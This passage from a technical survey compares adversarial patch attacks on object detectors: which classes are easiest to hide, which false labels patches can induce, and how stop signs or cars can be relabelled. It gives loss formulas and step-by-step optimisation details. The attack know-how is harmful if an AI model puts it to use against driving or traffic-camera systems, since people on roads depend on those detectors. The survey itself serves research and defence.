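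Finally, the variety of people's clothes and poses might help a pattern trained on them work on other classes. Such a pattern can't depend on the details of one coat or one posture, so the optimiser may have to find features that the detector uses for objects in general. The same variety would also make people harder to hide with a single pattern. But not every adversarial pattern is general in this way. Wu and colleagues put two patterns made to fool image classifiers on people, and AP on R50-C4 was 51.9 and 61.5, so both hid people less well than plain grey, at 45.9. Photographs of a cat and a dog also did worse than grey on that detector, at 50.8 and 50.9, so showing the detector a different kind of object isn't enough.

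The smaller training set seems the most likely reason that the horse patch failed against grey. People in the background of the training photographs seem the most likely reason that the bus and horse patches hid people. Neither reason explains all the results. A better test would use one detector and the same number of photographs for each class, and would repeat the bus and horse training with photographs that contain no people. If the person patch still performed best, variety would be a much more likely explanation.

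### Twenty-four classes with the patch beside the object

A patch placed some distance from the object avoids the problem of obstruction. Huang, Wang and colleagues used one in *New Threats against Object Detector with Non-local Block* to attack a Faster R-CNN with an added non-local block, which lets the features at one point in the image depend on every other point. They optimised the patch to lower the victim class's probability in every candidate box.

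The main victim class was the stop sign. In 4,073 images from 36 videos taken inside cars, the patch hid at least one detectable stop sign from the detector in 52.7% of cases. The rate was 7.6% on the same detector without the non-local block. The block improved detection but also gave a distant patch much more influence.

They then used the same method on 24 COCO classes, with photographs from the Open Images collection. Each class had at least 100 usable images and at most 2,000, half for training and half for testing. The average success rate was 69.9%, but the classes ranged widely:

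| Class | Success rate (%) | Class | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 99.3 | Person | 71.2 |
| Train | 97.0 | Bicycle | 55.7 |
| Cat | 96.4 | Car | 53.4 |
| Truck | 90.0 | Wine glass | 37.3 |
| Horse | 89.7 | Tie | 31.6 |
| Bus | 75.9 | Clock | 18.6 |

People ranked in the middle, 13th of the 24 classes. They were harder to hide than buses and horses, the reverse of the order in Wu and colleagues' test. The classes at the extremes, dogs and clocks, don't fit the variability argument, since dogs differ greatly in size, coat and pose, and clocks mostly have round faces with hands.

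Object size is a simpler explanation for some of these differences. The patch was 1.5 times the average height and width of the objects in each image, so larger objects got larger patches. Dogs, cats, trains and trucks often fill much of a photograph, while clocks, ties and wine glasses usually don't, so the patch for a clock would change far fewer pixels. Scaling the patch keeps its size constant relative to the objects, but it still changes the detector's input much more for some classes than for others.

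### A test in which people were the hardest to hide

In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) built a patch designed to work only when the attacker uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture in a particular direction. They tested eight classes that matter for driving, with the patch covering about 20% of each object. The overall success rate for hiding was 79.4% on Faster R-CNN, 94.0% on YOLOv3 and 91.9% on YOLOv5. "Person" was the hardest class to hide on all three detectors.

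This evidence for the variability argument is stronger because neither occlusion nor blur alone is likely to explain the successes. An attack counted as successful only if the detector missed the object with the trigger and found it without the trigger. The patch covered the same area both times, so objects hidden merely because the patch blocked them didn't count. In a road test, a similar blur with no patch hid a stop sign in only 3.3% of frames.

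The double condition makes the results harder to compare with Wu and colleagues' test, because the optimiser had to make the same pattern harmful under one blur and harmless otherwise. That compromise may be harder to reach for people than for other classes. Zhu and colleagues also used a different loss, which lowers the product of objectness and the victim's class score. Still, their finding shows that the low AP for people in the cross-class test isn't a general rule.

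Their experiments on image classifiers produced an even wider spread. On the network Inception v3, a patch succeeded more than 99% of the time when the target class was "traffic light" and 0.04% of the time when it was "trolleybus". Image classifiers have no boxes to remove, so success meant making the network output the target class. These rates therefore don't show which classes are easier to hide from a detector.

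### Flower patches and vehicles seen from above

Two other studies include several victim classes but reveal little about the differences between them.

Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images, to make patches that look like ordinary pictures of flowers. Each patch stayed at a fixed place in the image and was meant to suppress detection of every object around it. Using YOLOv3 as the detector, they trained the patches on 1,101 COCO images containing people, cars or bicycles and tested them on 45. The table shows average precision (AP).

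| Class | No patch | Black square | Ordinary adversarial patch | GAN-made patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80.3 | 55.2 | 28.4 | 32.0–46.0 |
| Car | 7.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.3–1.2 |
| Bicycle | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.2 |

The detector barely found cars and bicycles to begin with, so it means little that they seem to disappear almost completely. A black square alone reduced AP for bicycles to zero. Only the result for people is informative, where the flower patches lowered AP by 9 to 23 points more than the black square did, and the ordinary patch by 27. With just 45 test images, even these differences are uncertain.

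The GAN-made patch with the weakest effect on cars came from an earlier method and was optimised only on the people in INRIA. It left cars at 1.2, while the other GAN-made patches left them at 0.3 or 0.4. This difference is too small to support any conclusion, including that training on one class limits how well a patch works on others, which would be the opposite of Wu and colleagues' result.

In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) tried to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone photographs. Van Etten measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold and runs from 0 to 1. Without patches, the detector scored 0.72 on cars, 0.59 on buses, 0.46 on vans and 0.43 on trucks. Cars were also by far the most common of the four in the training data.

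Van Etten made 24 patches with different sizes, colours, levels of transparency and losses. The patches lowered the mean F1 score from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.49, but there are no scores for each class under attack. A fall from 0.55 to 0.49 could come entirely from cars, entirely from trucks, or from both. The four classes also resemble each other, and F1 counts a van that the detector labels as a car as a missed van. Van Etten designed some patches to cause this confusion, so the mean could fall even if the detector still found every vehicle.

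The drone tests show that a comparison of classes has to keep patch size and opacity constant. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better, with correlations of 0.83 for size and 0.76 for opacity, but they were also easier to spot. Van Etten trained a second detector to find the patches, and it scored 0.68 on average, higher than the original detector scored on unpatched vehicles. An attacker who uses a larger patch on a bus because buses are harder to hide may reveal where the bus is.

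### Hiding stop signs and sparing everything else

In Wu and colleagues' test, the optimisation did not penalise a patch for also hiding other classes. An attacker may want to avoid hiding them, since a car whose camera misses every object is more likely to raise an alarm than one that misses only stop signs. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues tried to hide one class while keeping the others detectable. Their patch is a transparent sticker with several blurry coloured ovals, placed on the camera lens. Because it affects the whole image, it can't spare other objects just by being placed away from them.

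They optimised the ovals' positions, sizes, shapes and colours against YOLOv5, using this loss:

$$\ell = 0.74\,\ell_{\text{stop}} + 0.15\,\ell_{\text{IoU}} + 0.10\,\ell_{\text{others}} + 0.01\,\ell_{\text{nps}}$$

$\ell_{\text{stop}}$ is the detector's confidence in the stop sign, and $\ell_{\text{IoU}}$ measures how well the predicted box fits the sign. $\ell_{\text{nps}}$ is the non-printability score. The term that protects the other classes is

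$$\ell_{\text{others}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{c \ne \text{stop sign}} \big|\,\text{conf}(c, \text{clean}) - \text{conf}(c, \text{patched})\,\big|$$

where $M$ is the number of classes in the image. It grows whenever the sticker changes the detector's confidence in anything else. The other classes were people, bicycles, cars, buses, trucks, traffic lights and fire hydrants.

In digital tests with eight ovals, AP for stop signs fell from 95.17 to 52.7, and AP for the other classes fell from 100 to 82.69. The other classes started at 100 because Zolfi and colleagues used the detector's own detections on clean images as the correct answers for them, not because the detector was perfect.

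The physical test used a webcam with the printed sticker on it to film driving videos playing on a computer screen. The table shows the percentage of objects that the detector missed.

| Sticker | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27 | 21.54 |
| Random ovals | 20.57 | 19.27 |
| Solid red | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| Solid cyan | 98.9 | 81.6 |

Compared with the random ovals, which are the important control, the optimised ovals hid 21.7 percentage points more of the stop signs and only 2.3 points more of the other objects. Almost all of the damage to other classes therefore came from having any coloured blobs on the lens, and optimising them added an effect largely specific to stop signs. The solid stickers hid far more stop signs, but they also made the camera nearly useless.

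That selectivity has limits. Zolfi and colleagues varied the maximum opacity of the ovals and measured AP again:

| Maximum opacity | Stop signs | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.85 | 98.26 |
| 0.3 | 70.13 | 88.25 |
| 0.5 | 51.75 | 81.93 |
| 0.7 | 38.61 | 78.76 |
| 0.9 | 36.55 | 70.45 |

Raising the opacity from 0.1 to 0.7 lowered the score for stop signs by 55 points and for the other classes by about 20. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the score for stop signs by only 2 more points and for the other classes by 8. Adding ovals had a similar effect. Going from three ovals to 15 lowered the score for stop signs from 91.15 to 47.9 and for the other classes from 95.44 to 72.49, but the last step, from ten to 15, lowered both by about 5 points.

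A patch can therefore hide one class without the others, at least partly, when the loss rewards it. Stop signs may be an easier case because few other objects in a street look like them. Zolfi and colleagues didn't test whether a patch could hide trucks but not cars and buses, which would probably be harder. They also pooled the seven other classes, so a large drop in detections of a rare one, such as fire hydrants, would hardly change the result.

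### Results from 2025 and 2026

Few studies report results for several victim classes on current detectors, because most recent work still hides only people. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* covers seven detectors but one victim class. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also deals only with person detectors. Even *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), which is about driving, defines its success rate for people alone. Its rule, that an attack fails if any predicted box overlaps the person even slightly, would also work for cars or cyclists.

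*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) again tests only people on detectors, and uses ImageNet classifiers to test its defence on other classes. One of the detectors, the recent transformer model RF-DETR, kept an AP of 72.74 on people under a patch attack with no defence. Wu and colleagues' person patch left much older detectors with a far lower AP, so the values in their cross-class test are a poor guide to current models. The ranking of people, buses and horses might also change, but no published study appears to have repeated the test on a detector from 2025 or 2026.

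The main recent exception is Na and colleagues' work on shop goods. Besides their digital tests, they put real snacks and model fruit on a shelf under a webcam, with printed patches. They chose five products of each kind at random and recorded 150 frames for each. On average, the patches hid snacks in 69.1% of frames and fruit in 77.6%. A noise patch caused errors in only four frames for one snack and two for one fruit, so obstruction contributed little. As in the digital tests, fruit was no harder to hide than factory-printed packets. But with five products in each group, one packet that was unusually hard to hide could account for much of the 8.5-point gap. The shelf test also used YOLOv5, a detector from 2020.

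## Choosing the label for a patch that stands alone

In a false-detection attack there is no victim class, so the attacker chooses only the target label. The patch hangs on a wall or lies in the road, and the attacker wants the detector to report it as, say, a cow. Some attackers also want the patch to make the detector miss every real object in the picture. A label can therefore do well because the detector reports it often or because the patch made for it suppresses many real objects, and studies differ in which of these they measure.

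### How DPatch works

In 2017, researchers made a patch that caused image classifiers to label a picture "toaster" whatever else was in it. Liu and colleagues pasted the patch into photographs and found that it did not fool Faster R-CNN. To fool a classifier, the patch has to outweigh everything else only once, but Faster R-CNN classifies thousands of candidate boxes separately. Liu and colleagues concluded that a patch has to attack the boxes' positions and class scores at the same time.

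Their method, DPatch, treats the patch as if it were the only object in the image:

1. Start with a small square of random pixels and paste it into a training photograph, by default in the top left corner.
2. Write a false annotation for the photograph. It contains the patch's own box and the target label, and nothing else. For a 40-pixel patch with the label "person", the annotation is [0, 0, 40, 40, 15]: position, width, height, and the number that stands for "person" in Pascal VOC.
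3. Run the detector and compute its ordinary training loss against this false annotation.
4. Use the gradients to change the patch's pixels, leaving the detector's weights alone.
5. Repeat with other photographs, about 200,000 times.

In the notation used earlier, the optimiser looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,s}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}\big(f(\mathcal{A}(x,\delta,s));\, y_t,\, B_t\big)\big]$$

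where $s$ is the patch's position, $B_t$ is its box, $y_t$ is the target label, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ is the loss that originally trained the detector.

The optimiser works on both the box and class parts of this loss, which also penalises confident boxes that match no annotation. The false annotation leaves out the horses and buses in the photograph, so the optimiser can lower the loss by making the detector treat them as background. Liu and colleagues checked this by counting where the detectors' candidate regions fell. The regions gathered in the corner when the patch was there and spread over the whole image when there was no patch.

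### Cow, tv, bike and boat

Liu and colleagues then trained patches with four different target labels against the same Faster R-CNN, each for 200,000 iterations. The table gives mAP over the 20 Pascal VOC classes.

| Target label | mAP |
|---|---|
| No patch | 75.10 |
| Cow | 0.38 |
| Tv | 0.98 |
| Bike | 24.72 |
| Boat | 33.50 |

The paper advises choosing "tv" or "cow" over "bike" or "boat" because the box part of the loss converged more easily for some labels than for others. With "bike", the class part fell to about zero after 100,000 iterations, but the box part was still high after 200,000. The detector classified the patch as a bike but drew badly fitting boxes around it.

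The detector did label the bike patch as a bike, but the patch failed to suppress detections of the real objects, which is mostly what mAP measures here. An attacker who only wants a false bike detection might find "bike" as good a choice as "tv".

Liu and colleagues don't explain why the box loss should depend on the label. One possible reason is that the second stage of Faster R-CNN normally learns a separate box correction for each class. The correction for televisions may fit a small square better than the one for bicycles, though that wouldn't explain why "cow" did so well.

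The comparison has other weaknesses. Liu and colleagues trained every patch for the same amount of time rather than until it converged. They judged more training unnecessary because the detector was already giving wrong answers. The tv patch stopped improving at about 180,000 iterations, but the bike patch might have improved with more training, so the ranking could reflect how fast each patch trained rather than how strong it could become. They also chose only four labels and report one result for each, so differences between random starts could account for part of the gap.

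Patch position and size probably don't account for it. A bike patch that moved around the image left mAP at 25.51, about the same as one fixed in the corner. Enlarging the cow patch from 20 to 80 pixels a side lowered mAP only from 0.38 to 0.29.

The difference between "cow" and "tv" is not meaningful. Under the tv patch, dogs, people and sofas each have an AP of 9.09, while the other 17 classes are all below 1 and average 0.09. One correct top-ranked box is enough for an AP of 9.09 under the 11-point formula, so three boxes that are correct by chance can account for nearly all of the tv patch's score. The printed mean of 0.98 is also wrong, since the 20 values average 1.44. None of this affects the much larger gap separating "cow" and "tv" from "bike" and "boat".

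The results for each class can also be misleading. The bike patch left AP at 41.09 for trains and 38.97 for cats, but at 0.03 for bikes. The low AP for bikes more likely comes from false detections than from the patch being especially good at hiding bikes. The detector probably reported a false bike with high confidence in almost every image, and all those errors ranked above the real bikes.

Liu and colleagues also made a patch with no target label, which reduced the same detector's mAP to 2.90. This patch was much better at disabling the detector than the patches targeting "bike" or "boat".

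### A retest with valid colours

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that DPatch's optimiser never limited pixel values to the valid range for an image. This was a serious flaw because the patches could contain colours that no screen or printer can reproduce. They reran the version without a target label on YOLOv3 and COCO, with and without the limit, and compared it with their own method.

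| Patch | mAP, unlimited colours | mAP, valid colours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| DPatch | 9.21 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter's | 0.25 | 13.8 |

Lee and Kolter roughly reproduced the original DPatch result with unlimited colours. With valid colours, DPatch was only slightly better than a random image. But the patch stayed in the corner at one size in the first test, while in the second it also moved, rotated, and changed in size and brightness. These changes may explain some of DPatch's loss of strength, though Lee and Kolter's own patch went through the same changes and remained much stronger.

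They suspect that the false annotation is the problem. It puts the only "real" object in a single cell of YOLO's grid, and the box responsible for that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, continuing to report everything else adds little to the loss. They write that the detector often found the patch with high confidence and still found the other objects. Liu and colleagues' bike patch had a similar result, although on a different detector.

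Lee and Kolter's own patch has no target label. It maximises the detector's loss on the true annotations, so every real object contributes to the attack. It did better than DPatch in both tests, which suggests that an attacker who wants to stop a detector from finding objects doesn't need to choose a label.

They didn't repeat the comparison of four labels, and no later study appears to have done so with valid colours. If the cow and tv patches were strong because of their impossible colours, the ranking of labels might not hold for a printed patch.

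### APRICOT: ten labels in print

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) tested printed patches designed only to make a detector report a particular object. They chose ten COCO labels: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. For each label, they made a square and a round patch against each of three detectors (Faster R-CNN and the one-stage models SSD and RetinaNet), giving 60 patches.

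The patches were made with an adaptation of the *ShapeShifter* method that dropped its restriction to the shape and colours of a stop sign. The optimiser pasted each patch into random COCO images at any rotation and at 5 to 50% of the image's size. In the summer of 2019, twenty volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 photographs of the printed patches in public places. Each patch was 10 inches across and appeared in 10 to 42 of the photographs.

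An attack counted as a success if the detector drew a box with a confidence above 0.30 and an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch. Braunegg and colleagues ignored boxes more than twice the size of the patch, since these probably belonged to something behind it, such as a bench. They counted separately how often the box had the chosen label and how often it had any label. For comparison, they pasted each patch digitally into 15 COCO images. The table gives success rates in percent.

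| Patch made for | Tested on | Chosen label, digital | Chosen label, photos | Any label, digital | Any label, photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| Faster R-CNN | SSD | 4 | 0 | 64 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | 37 | 5 | 84 | 34 |
| SSD | Faster R-CNN | 8 | 14 | 71 | 39 |
| SSD | SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| SSD | RetinaNet | 7 | 4 | 67 | 30 |
| RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | 14 | 1 | 72 | 33 |
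| RetinaNet | SSD | 1 | 0 | 62 | 15 |
| RetinaNet | RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

In the white-box setting, the detectors assigned the chosen label to 23 to 50% of digital patches but only 3 to 17% of photographed ones. Causing a false detection with any label was far easier. In the black-box setting, the detectors mostly did not assign the chosen label to digital patches, except that patches made for Faster R-CNN did nearly as well on RetinaNet as RetinaNet's own. In the photographs, patches made for SSD received the chosen label more often from Faster R-CNN than from SSD.

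Most of the drop in success rates from digital images to photographs may come from the smaller size of the photographed patches, rather than from printing, lighting and camera angle. The digital patches took up 5 to 25% of the image, and a typical photographed one only about 2%. Braunegg and colleagues also give the rates for small, medium and large patches. If the digital tests had contained these three groups in the same proportions as the photographs, the white-box rates for the chosen label would have been about 9% on Faster R-CNN, 6% on SSD and 8% on RetinaNet. The rates in the photographs were 17%, 6% and 3%. RetinaNet was the only detector with a lower rate in photographs than patch size would predict.

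The "any label" rates in the photographs depend mainly on the detector under test and hardly at all on the detector the patch was made for. Faster R-CNN detected something on 33 to 43% of the photographed patches from each of the three source detectors, and SSD on 15 to 20%. A brightly coloured card might produce such detections without any optimisation, but Braunegg and colleagues didn't photograph a control patch to test this.

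*DisPatch*, which retested 873 of the photographs in 2025, provides a rough substitute for a control. One of the defences it tested finds patches and paints them black. On Faster R-CNN, this cut the rate for the chosen label from 17.1% to 3.7%, but the rate for any label only from 58.9% to 39.8%. In some examples the detector reported the black shape as an object. The defence may have missed some patches, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the chosen label depends on the patch's pattern, while many of the other false detections occur without it.

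Rates for the chosen label were also low on other versions of the detectors. *DisPatch* reported 17.1% for Faster R-CNN, 1.7% for SSD and 5.9% for RetinaNet, all without a defence. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) found 7.97% with another Faster R-CNN, but this figure comes from 11 successes in 138 photographs of only six patches.

Braunegg and colleagues give no results for individual target labels. Their photographs could be sorted by label, but the results would be unreliable because each label has only two patches per detector and about 34 photographs of those two patches. At RetinaNet's success rate of 3%, that is about one success per label. Each volunteer also photographed three patches, so most patches probably had a single photographer, and a label could look strong because one volunteer stood closer.

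Zheng and colleagues have since built a much larger collection for testing defences, with 94 patches and 94,000 images. APRICOT's detectors are old and its exact rates are out of date.

### The shape of the patch

When a detector reported the wrong label in APRICOT, the label tended to depend on the patch's shape. In the digital tests, square patches often came out as kites and round ones as doughnuts. The pattern was less clear in the photographs, where round patches came out mostly as kites and umbrellas, and sometimes as frisbees, sports balls or doughnuts. Square ones came out as televisions, handbags, books and kites. Braunegg and colleagues suspect that "kite" was common for both shapes because kites and the patches are both brightly coloured.

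APRICOT optimised its patches for ten labels, including "apple" and "suitcase", but the outline and colours of the card favoured "kite" and "doughnut", which were not among the ten. The paper gives this mismatch as one reason why the chosen label was hard to get. If so, a round patch should suit "clock" or "apple", and a square one "microwave" or "laptop", but APRICOT can't confirm this because it doesn't report results for each label.

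The combined rates show no general advantage for either shape. In the white-box photographs, round patches got their chosen label more often on Faster R-CNN (23% against 12%) and RetinaNet (6% against 0%), but square patches did better on SSD (10% against 1%).

DPatch offers only weak support for matching a patch's shape to its label. Its patches were square, and "tv", a roughly rectangular object, was one of the two best labels, but the other, "cow", was just as good.

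### Comparisons with more labels

Zhu and colleagues (2023) made stand-alone versions of their blur-triggered patch for eight labels that matter for driving. For an attack to succeed, the detector had to report the patch under the chosen label when the trigger was on, in a box that overlapped the patch with an IoU of at least 0.5, and report nothing there when the trigger was off. Average success in digital tests was 91.0% on Faster R-CNN, 95.7% on YOLOv3 and 89.0% on YOLOv5. These rates are much higher than APRICOT's even though the conditions for success were stricter, so this kind of attack doesn't inherently have a low success rate.

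The labels still differed noticeably, and "car" was the easiest on all three detectors. The test images came from driving datasets, where cars are common, and a detector that uses the surroundings may falsely detect a car on a road more readily than most other objects. Zhu and colleagues didn't test their patches in other settings.

Na and colleagues (2025) compared far more labels, using the 21 snacks and 10 kinds of fruit from their hiding tests. They placed one patch at random in each image, sometimes on an item and sometimes on the background, and maximised the product of objectness and the target label's class score. Their success rate is the number of false detections with the target label divided by the number of objects in the test images. The table gives averages over all labels, in percent, for patches that started out grey or random.

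| Detector | Goods | Noise patch | Grey start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Snacks | 0.3 | 34.7 | 33.3 |
| YOLOv5 | Fruit | 0.6 | 44.6 | 47.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | Snacks | 2.3 | 20.4 | 22.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | Fruit | 2.0 | 47.3 | 42.4 |

The noise patch almost never produced the target label, so the optimised pattern is responsible for these detections. Success varied widely between labels around these averages. On YOLOv5, the best snack label reached 79%, and the best fruit label reached 100% from both starting patterns. Labels that were weak on one detector tended to be weak on the other.

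That agreement between two very different detectors is the best evidence so far that some labels are easier to produce than others. It doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' explanation well, since Na and colleagues' loss has no term for the bounding box. But both detectors learned from the same photographs, so that dataset may make these labels easier, perhaps through the fragile features that Na and colleagues suspect.

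The patches also took on the colours of the target product. Adding a loss term that rewards this similarity raised the average for fruit on YOLOv5 from 44% to at most 48%, a small gain compared with the differences between labels.

In webcam tests of printed patches, with five target labels for each type of goods, the average success rate was 24.0% for snacks and 44.6% for fruit. The detector never reported some of the labels. Those that worked on most products had also done well in the digital tests, so a digital trial gave a fair idea of which labels would work in print. But the false boxes were often the wrong size. In the digital tests, the detector usually drew a box no larger than the patch when the patch was on the background, but could draw one as large as a real product when the patch overlapped a product.

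The choice of label matters much less when the attacker can tamper with the detector's training. *DETOUR* (2026) describes a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the detector learns to give a chosen label whenever a certain trigger appears. Of three labels, "motorbike" had the highest success rate (85.3%) and "person" the lowest (84.7%), even though the dataset had 653 motorbikes and 12,608 people. Success with patches varies much more from label to label, probably because a patch can only exploit what the detector has already learned about each class, while a backdoor can add a new link between trigger and label.

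## Choosing the label for an object that is already there

A relabelling attack needs a victim class and a target label. Making a detector label a stop sign as a person is a different attack from the reverse. COCO's 80 classes allow 80 × 79 = 6,320 ordered pairs, and published experiments cover only a few of them.

The detector already recognises the object, so the patch must raise the target label's score above the true label's in every candidate box the detector might keep, without making the object go undetected. If the attack fails to produce the target label, the detector may keep the true label, report a different wrong label, or report nothing. Studies therefore often give separate rates for targeted success (the chosen label) and untargeted success (anything but the true label).

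### A stop sign read as a person or a ball

In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen and colleagues recoloured whole stop signs to make Faster R-CNN report something else. They chose stop signs because self-driving cars need to recognise them, and because a flat sign printed on paper still looks real to people, which a printed dog does not. In slightly simplified notation, they minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}_{cls}(r_i,\, y_{\text{target}})\right] + c\,\lVert \delta - x_o \rVert_2^2$$

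Here $\delta$ is the altered sign and $x_o$ is a picture of a real stop sign. The detector's first stage proposes the regions $r_1, \dots, r_m$ after the sign is given a random transformation $t$ and placed in a background photograph $x$. $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$ gets smaller as the second stage assigns the target label to a region with more confidence. The last term, weighted by $c$, penalises departures from the real sign.

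The detector's method of pruning proposals has no usable gradient, so at each step Chen and colleagues ran the first stage, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and used only the second stage's gradients to change the colours. They changed only the red area, not the white lettering, so that people could still read the sign.

They picked "person" and "sports ball" as target labels because both are fairly similar to stop signs in size and shape, though the similarity is easier to see for a ball than for a person. A very different label might require changing the sign so much that it would no longer look like a sign. They also found that the detector could recognize some classes, such as kites, at small scales, but not others, such as trucks. They suspected that the COCO dataset caused this difference. The difference matters for a road sign, which looks small to the camera at first and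 grows as the car approaches.

For each label they printed a strong version and a weak version, and photographed them indoors at 15 combinations of distance and angle. They also made signs with no target label. The table gives the share of views in which the chosen label scored highest, and the share in which "stop sign" did not.

| Sign | Penalty weight $c$ | Chosen label on top (%) | Stop sign not on top (%) |
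|---|---|---|---|
| Person, strong | 0.005 | 87 | 93 |
| Sports ball, strong | 0.002 | 40 | 93 |
| No target label, strong | 0.002 | | 73 |
| Person, weak | 0.01 | 13 | 13 |
| Sports ball, weak | 0.005 | 27 | 53 |
| No target label, weak | 0.005 | | 53 |

"Person" did much better than "sports ball" in the strong versions and worse in the weak ones. But the weak signs differed by only two successful views, with two for "person" and four for "sports ball". Chen and colleagues also set the penalty weight by hand for each label, and the weak person sign had twice the penalty of the weak ball sign, which alone could explain the reversal. The only weight used for both labels was 0.005, at which the strong person sign succeeded in 87% of views and the weak ball sign in 27%. The strong and weak signs came from different printers, so this comparison isn't clean either. Still, "person" was probably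 the easier label to reach, although a ball looks more like a stop sign.

The ball label worked much better from a distance. The detector reported a sports ball in all five views from 20 feet or more, but in only one of the ten closer views. It reported "cake" in eight of those ten. This fits the remark about scale, since balls are usually small in photographs. The person label worked at almost every distance, but with less confidence. Chen and colleagues counted any detection with confidence above 0.3. At the detector's default threshold of 0.5, the strong person sign would have succeeded in 9 of 15 views and the ball sign in 5.

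The detector labelled the strong sign with no target label as a clock in nine views, seven of them with a confidence of 0.99. The optimiser reached this label by moving away from "stop sign". "Clock" might therefore have been a better target than either of the labels that Chen and colleagues tried, at least at close and medium range.

They also filmed the strong signs from a car driving towards them, with a real stop sign alongside as a control. The detector found the real sign in every frame.

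| Sign | Frames | Chosen label | Other label | Stop sign | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 0 | 1 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 160 | 1 | 0 | 284 |
| No target label | 367 | | 6 | 0 | 361 |

In the single "other label" frame for the ball sign, the detector reported both an apple and a sports ball. It failed to detect the signs designed for relabelling in more than half of the frames. The sign with no target label made the detector miss the stop sign at least as often, so choosing a label would not have helped an attacker who wanted only that. The detector often reported a clock indoors but never on the road.

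The ball sign's pattern had something like a baseball or tennis ball in the upper right corner, and the detector drew its "sports ball" box around that part. Some of the sign's success may therefore be closer to a false detection on top of an undetected stop sign than to relabelling. The person sign, by contrast, had no features that people would recognise as a person.

These results come from one printed sign per version and one video per strong sign. The detector is now old, and the signs mostly failed against other detectors. The results are therefore better evidence that relabelling is possible than that one label works better than another.

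### Cars read as buses and trucks

Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, made one patch for the bonnets of many different cars. They imagined a roadside camera that helps control traffic lights and gives buses priority, so a driver would benefit if the detector labelled their car a bus.

Their loss has two opposing parts and a smoothness term:

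$$0.2\,\ell_{\text{car}} + 0.8\,\ell_{\text{target}} + 3\,\ell_{tv}$$

Minimising $\ell_{\text{car}}$ lowers the "car" score, and minimising $\ell_{\text{target}}$ raises the score of the chosen label, here "bus". The target label gets the larger weight because if the "car" score falls before the "bus" score has risen, the box drops below the detection threshold and the attack hides the car instead of relabelling it.

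The result also depends on which candidate boxes the optimiser uses. During training, some boxes lose the label "car" without gaining the label "bus", and an optimiser restricted to "car" boxes no longer includes them. Shapira and colleagues therefore recorded where the cars were in the unpatched frame and used every candidate box that overlapped one of them, whatever its current label. With all overlapping boxes, the patch made the detector label 94.6% of cars as buses, compared with 55.3% with "car" boxes alone.

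It also reduced double detections, in which the detector reports the same vehicle as both a car and a bus, from 42.6% to 12.2%. A double detection might be enough to get a green light, but it would also be an obvious sign that something was wrong.

The main test used YOLOv5 and 1,084 cars in video from one road camera. When Shapira and colleagues changed the target label from "bus" to "truck", success fell from 94.6% to 88.9%, and double detections, in which a "car" box remains, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. A car can count towards both rates. For buses they add up to 106.8%, so at least 6.8% of the cars must do so. Depending on the overlap, the patch turned between 82.4% and 87.8% of cars into buses without leaving a "car" box, and between 79.5% and 88.9% into trucks. "Truck" could therefore be just as good a label as "bus" when the attack must also remove the "car" box.

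A patch of random colours made the detector report 4.2% of these cars as buses, so the pattern matters. On video from a second camera, though, the random patch reached 13.3%, so some cars were evidently easy to misclassify as buses. There is no random-patch result for "truck", which could have a higher or lower baseline rate.

The patch also worked when Shapira and colleagues printed it and put it on two remote-controlled toy cars. The detector reported a bus in 95.9% of frames, compared with 3.7% for a printed random patch. Moving the patch to the toy's door left the success rate about the same, at 94.2%, but raised double detections from 7.5% to 33.3%. However, tests with toy cars on a floor give only limited evidence about cars on a road.

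These rates are far above those for the stop signs. The detector, the loss and the test conditions also differ, so the similarity between cars and buses may not explain the gap. Shapira and colleagues tried only vehicle labels. A patch that made the detector label cars as people or kites, with everything else the same, would have shown how much the similarity helped.

### When the wrong label changes nothing

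Many studies count an attack as successful if the detector reports a car as a truck. The mistake may make no difference to a self-driving car that has to avoid hitting the vehicle. Hoory and colleagues had this problem in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, where they displayed patches on flat screens attached to a parked car. Their attack only had to stop YOLOv2 from reporting "car", and in some frames the detector reported "bus" or "truck" instead.

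They responded by attacking a group of labels together:

$$J = \alpha\, L_{tv} + \sum_{y \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_p),\, y\big), \qquad C = \{\text{car, bus, truck}\}$$

where $x_p$ is the image with the patches in it. The attacker still doesn't choose a target label here, but rules out the labels that would make the attack pointless. This falls between lowering the score of the victim class alone and lowering the scores of all classes. Hoory and colleagues picked the group by hand and suggested that language-processing methods could do it automatically.

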